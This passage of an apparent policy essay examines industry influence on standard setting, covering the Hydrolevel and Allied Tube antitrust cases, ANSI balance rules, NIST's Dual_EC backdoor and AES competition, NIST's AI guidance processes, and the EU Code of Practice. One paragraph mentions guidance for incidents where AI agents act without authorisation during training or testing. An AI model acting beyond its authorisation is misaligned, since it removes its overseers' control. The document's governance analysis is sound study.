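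In *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, Rescorla reported that connections using a draft of TLS 1.3 failed 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points more often than those using TLS 1.2. Engineers could not have found this by studying the draft's text. An experimental version, altered to get past the faulty network equipment, failed no more often than TLS 1.2. The failures were also a security problem. If a browser retries a failed connection with the older protocol, an attacker can force it onto that protocol by breaking the first attempt.

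Google's engineers presented measurements from Chrome to the group in November 2017. The minutes (IETF, 2017) record strong consensus for the changes, but the chairs wanted Mozilla's data to roughly confirm Google's before going further. The main change made a new connection look like an old one resuming, partly by filling a disused field with a meaningless value. According to Cloudflare, this made the protocol somewhat less elegant but no less secure. Chrome and Firefox then enabled TLS 1.3 by default, and its share of connections to Cloudflare's sites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% by May 2018.

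The banks and the browser makers both told the group what would break in practice. The browser makers' claim was easier to accept, because a competitor could check it and the remedy left the protection intact. The banks gave no comparable measurements of how the change would affect them, and they wanted to remove the protection, at least on their own servers.

Still, the companies that prevailed were not neutral. Rescorla worked for Mozilla, edited the standard and was a security director when the IETF complained to ETSI. In a study of how TLS 1.3 spread, Holz, Hiller and colleagues discuss how large companies lead the development of web protocols that the rest of the internet then has to adopt. Only a company with a widely used browser or a very large network can test a draft on millions of real connections, so the working group depended on a few such companies for the evidence that decided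 the matter.

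## Boiler and electrical codes: manufacturers who bent safety standards

IETF working groups do not count votes, so a company can't win an argument there by sending more people. Many older standards bodies decide by vote or leave a question to one committee officer. In two disputes from the 1970s and 1980s that reached the US Supreme Court, American manufacturers exploited these procedures to keep out a competitor's product. The judgments draw on sworn testimony and internal company papers, which most research on standard setting lacks.

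### An unofficial reply about boilers

If the water in a heating boiler runs too low, the boiler can overheat or even explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel when the water falls to a set level. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit that relies heavily on volunteers from industry and government, sets the requirements for cutoffs in its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. The code is only advisory, but 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted it, according to the source for this account, the US Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982).

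McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs for decades. Its device used a float that dropped with the water. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began to sell a cutoff with a fixed probe. Boiler water surges and bubbles, so the probe could briefly lose contact with the water while the level was still safe. Hydrolevel therefore built in a short delay before the fuel stopped. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, a customer of McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

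John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted, revised and interpreted the code's section on heating boilers. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an insurance executive. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, worded to get a negative answer. Another vice president of McDonnell & Miller sent it. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they did all questions about his section. He could answer without consulting the rest of the subcommittee if he treated his answer as an "unofficial communication". An ASME employee signed Hardin's text without checking it and mailed it on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

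The code required the cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the boiler's gauge glass. Hardin replied that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An appeals court later pointed out that a manufacturer could still ensure this by mounting the device higher. If the water falls an inch a minute and the delay lasts 30 seconds, a probe one inch above the required level stops the fuel with half an inch to spare.

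McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time the committee took up the complaint in May 1972, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. In its June reply, the committee conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but at James's suggestion it ended with a warning about them, and customers stayed wary. In 1974 ASME investigated after a newspaper story and concluded that its officials had acted properly. It had not discovered that James helped write the original question, which came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets for salvage value except the legal claim.

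The wording of the code had not changed, so a researcher who looked for influence in the usual way, by comparing drafts with the final text, would have found nothing. After a code is written, someone still has to say how it applies to products its drafters did not foresee, and that work attracts much less attention than the drafting. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, so a full committee could hardly debate each one.

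The case also contains the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss require, which researchers seldom find. In November 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on, praising his success in getting code-writing groups to "legislate" for the company's products. The executive called this a planned strategy and said it had helped the company win over 70% of the market.

### Why the society had to pay

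McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the trial court ordered it to pay more than $7 million. The appeals court found that sum excessive and sent it back for recalculation. ASME argued that it should not be liable for officials who had acted to benefit a manufacturer rather than ASME.

The US Supreme Court rejected this argument. Five justices held that a standards body is liable under antitrust law for what its agents do with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders have reason to believe the agents are acting for it. A sixth justice agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The majority reasoned that if the society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its volunteers. They also reasoned that only the society could supervise all of them. The ruling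 did not cover interpretations made in good faith and reasonably supported by health or safety concerns.

Justice Powell, dissenting with two others, objected that ASME, a nonprofit that gained nothing from the scheme, faced a far larger bill than the companies that did gain. He also thought that a society has much less control over volunteers than a company has over its staff, and that ASME might stop answering questions. But after the dispute ASME had already begun to publish all written questions about its codes together with its replies. While reviewing replies for publication, it found and corrected technical errors in a few that had nothing to do with any scheme.

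### 230 new members for one vote

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. Many state and local governments adopt the code with little or no change, and many insurers refuse to cover buildings that do not follow it. The code covers conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Almost all conduit was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began to offer conduit made of polyvinyl chloride, a plastic it said was more pliable and cheaper to install. One of the NFPA's expert panels had approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit in December 1979. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

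The US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes what happened next. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and its sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic. They recruited 230 people. Allied recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid over $100,000 for membership, registration and attendance, or at least $430 per recruit. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. Few recruits had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke.

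The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as planned, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164. The association had more than 31,500 members by the time of the judgment, so fewer than 3% of them decided a rule for much of the country, and the recruits made up less than 1%. Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which replied that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

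Scientists also had reason to fear that plastic conduit might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury accepted that Allied acted partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. The jury still found that Allied had "subverted" the process. The NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The steel companies could have argued for a similar height limit in 1980, which would have dealt with the high-rise risk. The vote instead kept plastic conduit out of the code entirely for three years.

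In both cases the outcome looked like extra caution about safety. This is closer to Stigler's worry, that rules would keep competitors out, than to most experts' fear that AI rules will be weakened.

### What the steel companies could and couldn't do

The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. Allied argued that American antitrust law lets companies lobby the government together, even for a law that harms a competitor. Courts call this Noerr immunity, after a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers. Allied said that influencing the electrical code amounted to influencing legislation, because governments routinely turned the code into law. The trial judge agreed and set aside the verdict, but the appeals court reversed his decision.

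The US Supreme Court ruled for Indian Head by seven votes to two. No government had given the NFPA official authority, and many of the people who voted had money at stake. A company may present accurate scientific evidence to a standards body, argue hard for its view, and lobby legislatures directly. But it loses its antitrust immunity if it fills the deciding body with people who share its economic interest. Following the body's rules does not protect the company if those rules contain no adequate safeguard against bias.

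The two dissenters feared the decision would expose the NFPA and everyone who helps write such codes to antitrust suits. The majority answered that its ruling covered only parties with an economic interest who exercise decision-making power, not those who merely try to persuade.

The ruling is narrow. The jury compensated Indian Head only for customers it lost because the code excluded its product, and awarded nothing for governments writing the code into law, although Allied itself maintained that most of the harm to competition came from governments adopting the code. The Court also did not consider whether the NFPA was liable for leaving its meeting open to this tactic. Indian Head had sued the association but dropped those claims before trial, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade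 Commission filed in support of Indian Head in the appeals court. The two judgments therefore cover different defendants, with *Hydrolevel* holding a standards body liable for its officials' conduct and *Allied Tube* leaving a company open to damages for packing a vote.

Lawsuits are also a slow remedy. Hydrolevel lost its business before the trial, and eight years passed between the vote on plastic conduit and the final judgment.

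### Openness, balance and appeals

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private body that accredits American standards organisations and approves their texts as American National Standards. Its rules (ANSI, 2025) require accredited organisations to admit anyone with a direct and material interest and to avoid undue financial barriers. Openness alone would not have stopped Allied, whose plan relied on its recruits being able to join easily. ANSI therefore also prohibits dominance by any one interest, which it defines as influence gained through "superior leverage, strength, or representation" at the expense of other views.

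Under the traditional balance rule, no interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than one-third of a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority of a committee that writes other standards. The effect of these limits depends on the voting rule. In ANSI's example of consensus, a majority of members vote and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, are in favour.

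If manufacturers hold 10 of the 30 seats on a committee writing a safety standard, and everyone votes but only the manufacturers object, the standard passes with 20 of 30 votes. If three of the other members don't vote, only 17 of 27 approve. That is 63%, short of the two-thirds needed, so the manufacturers block the standard. On a committee for something other than safety, manufacturers could hold 15 of the 30 seats and block any text without help.

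So the one-third limit works only if the other members vote. ANSI reduces this problem by requiring organisations to let absent members vote before or after a meeting. ANSI describes the limit as the historical criterion, and an organisation can ask for approval of a different one. A committee that exceeds the limit must seek out members from other interests, but it need not stop work. Reviewers and auditors may ask for evidence of that outreach (ANSI, 2021). Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

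The limit alone might not have saved plastic conduit either. The 230 recruits cast at most 29% of the votes, which is below one-third, although some existing members also worked for steel companies. A committee with fixed membership would have been better protection, because nobody could have enrolled 230 voters shortly before the meeting. The IETF's method would also have defeated the plan, since its chairs weigh technical objections and the recruits offered none.

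ANSI also requires a written procedure for appeals. The losing side can appeal first to the standards organisation and then to ANSI. These rules give an appellant stronger grounds than Indian Head had in 1980, because the ban on dominance covers conduct that breaks no voting rule. ANSI requires much less for interpretations. Each organisation must file an interpretations policy, and only that organisation may issue official interpretations of its standard. Neither requirement prevents the person who wrote a question from drafting the answer, and Hardin's letter was unofficial anyway.

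### How federal agencies rely on private standards

By 1984, according to the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, more than 420 private organisations had issued 32,000 standards, and government regulations incorporated many of them. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) explains how agencies should apply this law. "Impractical" includes standards that would not serve the agency's purposes, so an agency can reject a weak consensus standard and write its own. But it must report its reasons, and it may lack the staff to make the case.

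To count as a consensus body under the Circular, an organisation must be open and balanced, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by general agreement. The Circular sets no numerical limit for balance, but it requires "meaningful involvement" by many kinds of participants and rules out dominance by any one of them. The draft had replaced the older phrase "balance of interest" with "balance of representation". After some commenters questioned the change, the office settled on "balance", partly to give bodies flexibility in how they measure it. It also dropped a clause that would have guaranteed participation "at all stages", after many commenters complained of the burden. Several others wanted stronger requirements, and the office added the ban on dominance by a single interest in response to their comments.

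Before using a body's standard, agencies are supposed to check how far the body met these conditions and whether fees or other barriers kept out small companies and public interest groups. They should also prefer performance standards, which specify a result and leave the method open. Such standards give a newcomer like Hydrolevel room for a different design, but they also leave more questions for whoever interprets the text.

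### Whether balance rules work

There is little evidence that balance rules reduce industry influence, and neither judgment tested one. *Allied Tube* gives them slight support. The groups that wrote the electrical code included manufacturers, the electricians' union, contractors, builders, hospitals and testing laboratories, and an expert panel drawn from them approved plastic conduit before an open meeting rejected it. In *Hydrolevel*, the larger committee at least withdrew the claim that the code prohibited time delays, but a letter drafted by one man had already harmed Hydrolevel. A proper test would compare similar standards written with and without a balance rule, as Simcoe compared binding and non-binding documents at the IETF.

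The main objection to balance rules is that companies can get around the categories, which each standards organisation draws up for itself. In notices published by ANSI, the NFPA listed nine, including manufacturers, installers, insurance and "special experts", while the developer of a standard for cash machines used only three. With more categories, companies that share a commercial interest can occupy more seats without any one category exceeding its limit. Allied's recruits included independent sales agents, whom an organisation could class as distributors rather than manufacturers. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance requirement, but a complainant would have to show that this was the purpose.

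Consultants are harder to classify, which is also a problem in the European committees that write standards for the AI Act. ANSI normally classes a consultant by the interests of the employer or sponsor they represent, and members must disclose outside funding. But it defines a sponsor as an organisation that pays specifically for the person's committee work. A consultant who earns a living from manufacturers but personally pays to attend might therefore count as an independent expert. Other members can ask for a colleague's affiliation and category, but the answer depends on what that colleague disclosed.

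A committee member's industry label can be accurate but misleading. On ASME's subcommittee, James would have counted as a manufacturer and Hardin as an insurer, but the conglomerate ITT held a controlling interest in Hardin's employer and, within a year of the letter, had also bought McDonnell & Miller.

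## NIST: from a compromised cryptographic standard to AI guidance

In the earlier cases, the standard setters were private bodies and the parties with most to gain were usually companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce and writes standards that protect the federal government's unclassified computer systems. Companies around the world adopt many of these standards voluntarily. NIST's best-documented failure involved another government agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. The NSA was a co-author that knew more than NIST did and stood to gain from a weak standard. This was not regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because no industry was shaping the standard for its own benefit, but AI companies are in a similar position to the NSA's when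 NIST writes guidance on AI.

### An adviser with two missions

NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, consulted the NSA on its first encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, which began as an IBM design. The NSA altered the S-boxes, the tables that the cipher uses to scramble data, without explaining why, and many people suspected sabotage. Researchers later discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small differences between messages pass through a cipher, and concluded that the new tables protected DES against it. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's outside advisory committee, VCAT, includes reports by individual experts on this episode.

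The NSA also pushed for a 56-bit key. According to Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, the original proposal was 64 bits, which would have given an attacker 256 times as many keys to try. He knew of no technical reason for the cut. Steven Lipner of Microsoft agreed that the shorter key weakened the cipher but noted that it also made DES easier to build into 1970s hardware. NIST therefore had no simple rule for handling the NSA's advice and needed its own experts to tell the helpful changes from the harmful ones.

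### How a random number generator can have a back door

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. Computers make them with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret into a long stream of random-looking bits. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

In 2006 NIST published a guideline, SP 800-90, that recommended four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC for short), came from the NSA. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together by a set rule. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is infeasible. In its 256-bit version, the generator repeats three steps:

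1. It starts with a secret number, s.
2. It multiplies Q by s, takes one coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the other 240.
3. It multiplies P by s and uses one coordinate of that point as the next secret.

Suppose that whoever chose the points also knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one block of output, this person can try all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits to get a list of candidates for the point sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the point that supplies the next secret. The next block of output shows which candidate was right, and the person can then compute everything the generator will produce. Other people can't do this without d, and they can't tell from P and Q whether anyone has it.

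### The warnings and why they failed

The NSA first contributed Dual_EC to X9, a standards committee for the financial industry, where NIST supplied the editor. According to the VCAT review, NIST staff asked in October 2004 where Dual_EC's points had come from. The security firm Cygnacom relayed the answer that the NSA had said not to talk about it. In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone filed a patent application that described how someone could choose the points so as to keep an "escrow key", and how to prevent this. Members of the X9 committee, including NIST, knew of the problem that year.

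In 2006 researchers found a separate fault, a bias in the output that made it fail statistical tests for randomness. In August 2007 two Microsoft engineers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented the possible back door at a major cryptography conference, and the security writer Bruce Schneier described it in Wired that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and so had no plans to withdraw the generator.

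NIST later opened enough of its records for reviewers to compare what critics reported with what the guideline finally contained.

| Issue | What critics reported | Final text | Correction or concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased output | The stream fails statistical tests, and dropping more bits would fix it | Unchanged, after the NSA said the fix was unnecessary | Concession |
| Possible back door | Whoever chose the points may be able to predict the output | Added a method for generating other points verifiably at random | Correction |
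| Default points | The NSA's own points are the ones under suspicion | Recommended the NSA's points and required them in products seeking federal validation | Concession that undid most of the correction |

Dropping more bits to remove the bias would also have closed the back door, because an attacker would have had too many candidates to try. Dropping 100 bits instead of 16 would have left about 10^30 candidates. Felten thought this might explain why the NSA argued against dropping more bits.

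NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked the wrong question, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?", when they should have asked whether to recommend an algorithm that could have one. They had considered a back door unlikely. The Department of Defense was already using Dual_EC, and the NSA wanted existing devices to qualify for validation. Some companies had also built products from the committee's drafts, which became an argument against changes. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the review, found the argument about existing devices very weak. Two machines don't need the same random number generator to communicate, so NIST could have allowed other points without breaking compatibility.

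Weak procedures made the problem worse. Felten observed that a committee such as X9 works by compromise and will often accept a proposal that has one determined backer and seems harmless. NIST then adopted much of X9's text without reexamining it. Few outsiders could study X9's drafts because they were not freely available. NIST also handled objections informally and kept poor records of how it had resolved them.

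NIST's lack of expertise probably mattered most. The NSA supplied two of the four generators in SP 800-90, Hash_DRBG and Dual_EC. NIST's staff understood the mathematics behind Hash_DRBG and commented on it substantially, and reviewers have found no sign of a problem with it. But NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, so its staff deferred to the NSA on Dual_EC, the generator that was compromised, and spent their limited time on the parts they knew.

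### The review of 2014

In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC and reopened the guideline for comment. The following April, according to Physics World, it announced that it would remove the generator. By then more than 50 NIST-validated products or components included it, and some versions of a widely sold software library from the security company RSA used it by default.

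NIST's director asked the advisory committee for an outside review, and the committee recruited seven experts, three of whom worked for Google, Microsoft and Visa. These companies wanted a stronger text because, as Lipner explained, foreign customers who distrust NIST's standards also distrust the American products that use them. The companies' interest matched the public's here, much as the large auditors' interest did when they faced lawsuits over unreliable accounts.

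The reviewers disagreed about how much the record proved. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door, and believed NIST had trusted in good faith that there was none. Lipner saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately undermined the generator. Preneel called NIST negligent but could not decide whether it had been complicit, because he had not seen its internal documents. The NSA was still vetting its correspondence with NIST for release and sent nobody to the reviewers' main meeting. Even after a leak, a public scandal and a formal inquiry, the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for remained incomplete.

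The reviewers agreed more readily on the remedies. NIST could have chosen new points in a public ceremony, or scrambled the output in a final step so that nobody could work backwards from it. Either would have removed the need to trust the NSA. The reviewers also wanted more in-house cryptographers. Felten urged NIST to re-examine its agreement with the NSA, which let a joint working group of the two agencies see certain proposals before the public did. The 1989 version blocked action on any disputed proposal until senior officials, or even the president, resolved the dispute. Felten thought someone might have read this as an NSA veto. The 2010 version dropped that clause.

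### The AES competition

NIST already had a method for choosing an algorithm without trusting any single expert. In 1997 it announced a competition to replace DES. Teams from several countries submitted designs. NIST accepted fifteen in 1998 and cut the list to five in 1999. Anyone could publish an attack on any candidate, and rival teams had good reason to look for one. IBM and RSA's research laboratory each had a design among the five finalists. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it issued the design as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

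The companies had as much to gain from winning as any manufacturer in the boiler or conduit disputes, and they knew as much about ciphers as NIST did. But they had to make their case in public, before rivals who were searching for their mistakes. NIST also asks the winners of its competitions to give up intellectual property claims, so anyone can use the results without paying royalties. Lipner and Preneel both cited the AES competition and the later SHA-3 hash function competition as examples of how NIST should work.

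Competitions are slow and expensive, however, and the one for AES took almost five years. They also depend on a clear test of failure. A cryptographer who breaks a cipher can publish the attack, and others can repeat it. It is much harder to show that a recommended test for AI models is too lenient, because the harm it misses may never occur, or may occur for other reasons.

### New rules for cryptography

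NIST adopted new procedures in March 2016 after two public drafts. The procedures require NIST to post and answer every comment on a draft, as far as the law allows, and to publicly explain every substantive change (NIST, 2016). It must also explain where any constants in a new algorithm come from, which would have ruled out the unexplained P and Q. It must acknowledge every contribution that significantly affects a text. If another agency designed an algorithm, NIST must name that agency, even where the law protects the names of individual NSA staff. If confidential information affects a standard, NIST promises to make every effort to publish a meaningful summary.

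The rules leave the relationship with the NSA in place. A federal statute requires NIST to consult the NSA, the technical staff of the two agencies meet monthly, and NSA employees may still co-author guidelines. But outsiders should now be able to see what the NSA contributed. NIST also promised to review the procedures every five years, but in August 2025 its project page, *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016), still listed only the 2016 edition.

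### The AI Risk Management Framework

The 2016 rules cover only cryptography, but NIST's first major guidance on AI still followed a fairly open process. Congress ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST asked for information that July, issued a concept paper in December and published two drafts in 2022. It held three public workshops and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, which it posted online. It published the final version in January 2023.

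The framework organises the work of an AI developer or user under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations identify a system's risks, find ways to measure them and assign responsibility for them, but it sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A hidden weakness like Dual_EC's is unlikely because any reader can judge each recommendation, but the text may be too general to constrain anyone. General guidance suits companies, but NIST also needs guidance that works for both hospitals and chatbot developers, so the generality is weak evidence of industry influence.

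### The consortium and the centre

In late 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models and write guidance. Companies joined its work through a consortium that NIST announced in February 2024 and that grew to more than 280 organisations, as MeriTalk reported. The institute also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the reference page *US AI Safety Institute*.

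In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the government's approach to AI models: "we're not going to regulate it". In 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

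The centre's duties can conflict. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists both evaluating whether models pose risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An official who finds a serious fault in an American model may therefore give foreign regulators an argument that the centre is supposed to oppose. Companies welcome this kind of mandate, but an elected administration chose it openly, so their approval alone is not evidence of capture.

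The consortium moved in the same direction in May 2026, when NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from its name and gave it a wider focus on innovation and adoption, a change FedScoop described as continuing a trend away from safety. The consortium has six task groups, on subjects such as evaluation methods, documentation and chemical and biological security. Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply. NIST selects members first come, first served, which does nothing to balance companies against other groups.

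NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, prescribes the only public statement that members may make about the consortium and asks them to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Some of this is sensible, since a company could otherwise present its membership as a government endorsement of its products. But the restrictions also make it harder for a university or advocacy group to tell the public that a task group is giving way to the companies in it. Only people named in a member's agreement may take part, whereas IETF working groups are open to anyone.

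### How CAISI wrote its guidance

The centre's guidance is mostly about how to test AI systems. In January 2026 it published a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. In the accompanying NIST notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI said the practices reflected its experience evaluating advanced models with "leading U.S. AI organizations", together with research at NIST and elsewhere.

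AI companies have useful experience that few outsiders share. Relying on it recreates some of the dependence that went wrong with Dual_EC, since a reader can't see which company's model a practice came from or what the tests found. The comparison has limits, though, because only someone with the secret number could have proved that Dual_EC had a back door, while a university laboratory can try a recommended testing method on a model with public weights and report whether it works. This is harder for practices that matter mainly for unreleased models.

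Two other documents from 2026 depend less on private experience. According to NIST, AI 800-3 makes a statistical argument, which statisticians can check, about how evaluators should analyse their results. AI 800-4 collects findings from workshops with practitioners and a review of published research.

In October 2026 the centre issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without authorisation during training or testing, including shutting down the activity, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists the centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, as its authors. The NSA was again NIST's co-author, but this time the first page listed it. The introduction does not list which companies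 the agencies consulted, although the main audience is companies that train advanced models. NIST had also held an open workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop report only on 2 November, after the practices had come out.

### Which comments the public can read

NIST's AI documents treat comments in different ways, and the differences decide whether anyone can check for industry influence later.

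When the AI Safety Institute revised AI 800-1, its draft on the misuse of powerful models, in January 2025, it accepted comments by email or through a public docket, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). Later that year NIST asked for views on an outline for a "zero draft" on testing AI systems, a preliminary text that it would hand to private standards bodies. It said submissions would become part of the public record and that it might credit significant contributors. For AI 800-2, by contrast, CAISI wrote that it "does not plan to publish this feedback", though emails might be subject to disclosure. In August 2026 NIST (2026) said it "may release comments" on AI 200-2, another draft, which is for people who run or read AI evaluations.

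As a result, nobody outside the agency can do for AI 800-2 what the reviewers did for SP 800-90. A researcher can compare the January draft with any later version, but can't see which company asked for a change or whether a university asked for the opposite. A Freedom of Information Act request might produce the emails, but it takes time and the agency may black out passages. Some comments are public because their writers posted them. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups praised the draft and asked NIST to expand it. But a company that wants a requirement removed has less reason to post its letter.

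Confidentiality may bring in better information, since a company might describe a failed test to CAISI but not to its competitors. The earlier study of AI comments could not measure what companies share confidentially. Under the cryptography rules, NIST is already asked to publish a summary when it relies on restricted information. CAISI could accept confidential evidence on the same terms and publish all other evidence.

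Less is public about the agreements with developers. The centre's page mentions voluntary agreements with companies and evaluators but does not name the companies or give the terms. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News reported on it that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell what a company promised or what it received in return.

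### The AI process beside the cryptography rules

The 2016 procedures don't apply to NIST's AI work, so NIST breaks no rule by running that work differently. They are still a fair standard of comparison, because NIST wrote them after relying too heavily on an expert organization with its own interests.

| Cryptography rule since 2016 | AI guidance in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Allow at least 30 days for comments on a draft guideline | Met: 60 days for AI 800-2 and 90 for a draft of November 2026 |
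| Post every comment and respond to it | Varies: public record for the zero draft, no plan to publish for AI 800-2 |
| Give a public reason for every substantive change | No such commitment in the notice for AI 800-2 |
| Acknowledge contributions that significantly affect the text | Met for agencies in the October 2026 practices; the notice for AI 800-2 leaves the companies unnamed |
| Summarise confidential information that affects the text | No such commitment in the notice for AI 800-2 |
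| Explain the origin of constants | No direct counterpart; the closest would be the test results behind each practice |
| Consider an open competition | No competition between rival texts, though anyone could comment on the zero draft |
| Keep enough expertise to decide independently | Doubtful, given the centre's budget and turnover |

The November draft in the first row is about "uplift", meaning how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027.

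NIST's AI process does best at giving outsiders time to comment and worst at telling them how their comments were handled. Each missing commitment would take some staff time, but none requires a new law or a competition. Publishing reasons for changes would probably help most, because readers could then tell corrections from concessions to companies without seeing any company's secrets.

The US centre for AI safety receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking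 why. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might then soften findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more influence and money.

OpenAI was among those that asked for more money and support for the centre. A company may want a competent public tester because its customers will trust the results, just as Google and Microsoft had reason to want sound cryptography. It may also prefer a friendly federal agency to stricter rules elsewhere, such as the state laws on frontier developers. Either way, the centre needs enough specialists to recognise when a company's advice is wrong. NIST had no elliptic-curve expert when it accepted Dual_EC, and it took nearly eight years and a leak from inside the NSA to undo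 the decision.

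## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union took a different approach from NIST. Its AI Act puts binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote the voluntary Code of Practice, which describes one way to meet those duties. Companies met the drafters in separate workshops and decided at the end whether to sign the code.

### What signing the Code does

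Under Article 53 of the Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. These providers must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

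Article 56 provides for a code that turns these duties into working rules, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explained when the first draft appeared. The drafters expected the Code to fill the gap until harmonised standards exist. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises companies that sign and follow the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find its own way to show that it meets them.

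### Who wrote it, and who could reach them

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024 to lead four working groups and write the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests. Companies therefore supplied input but were not co-authors. The 13 had less authority than FASB's members, however, because the Commission and the AI Board still had to approve the text.

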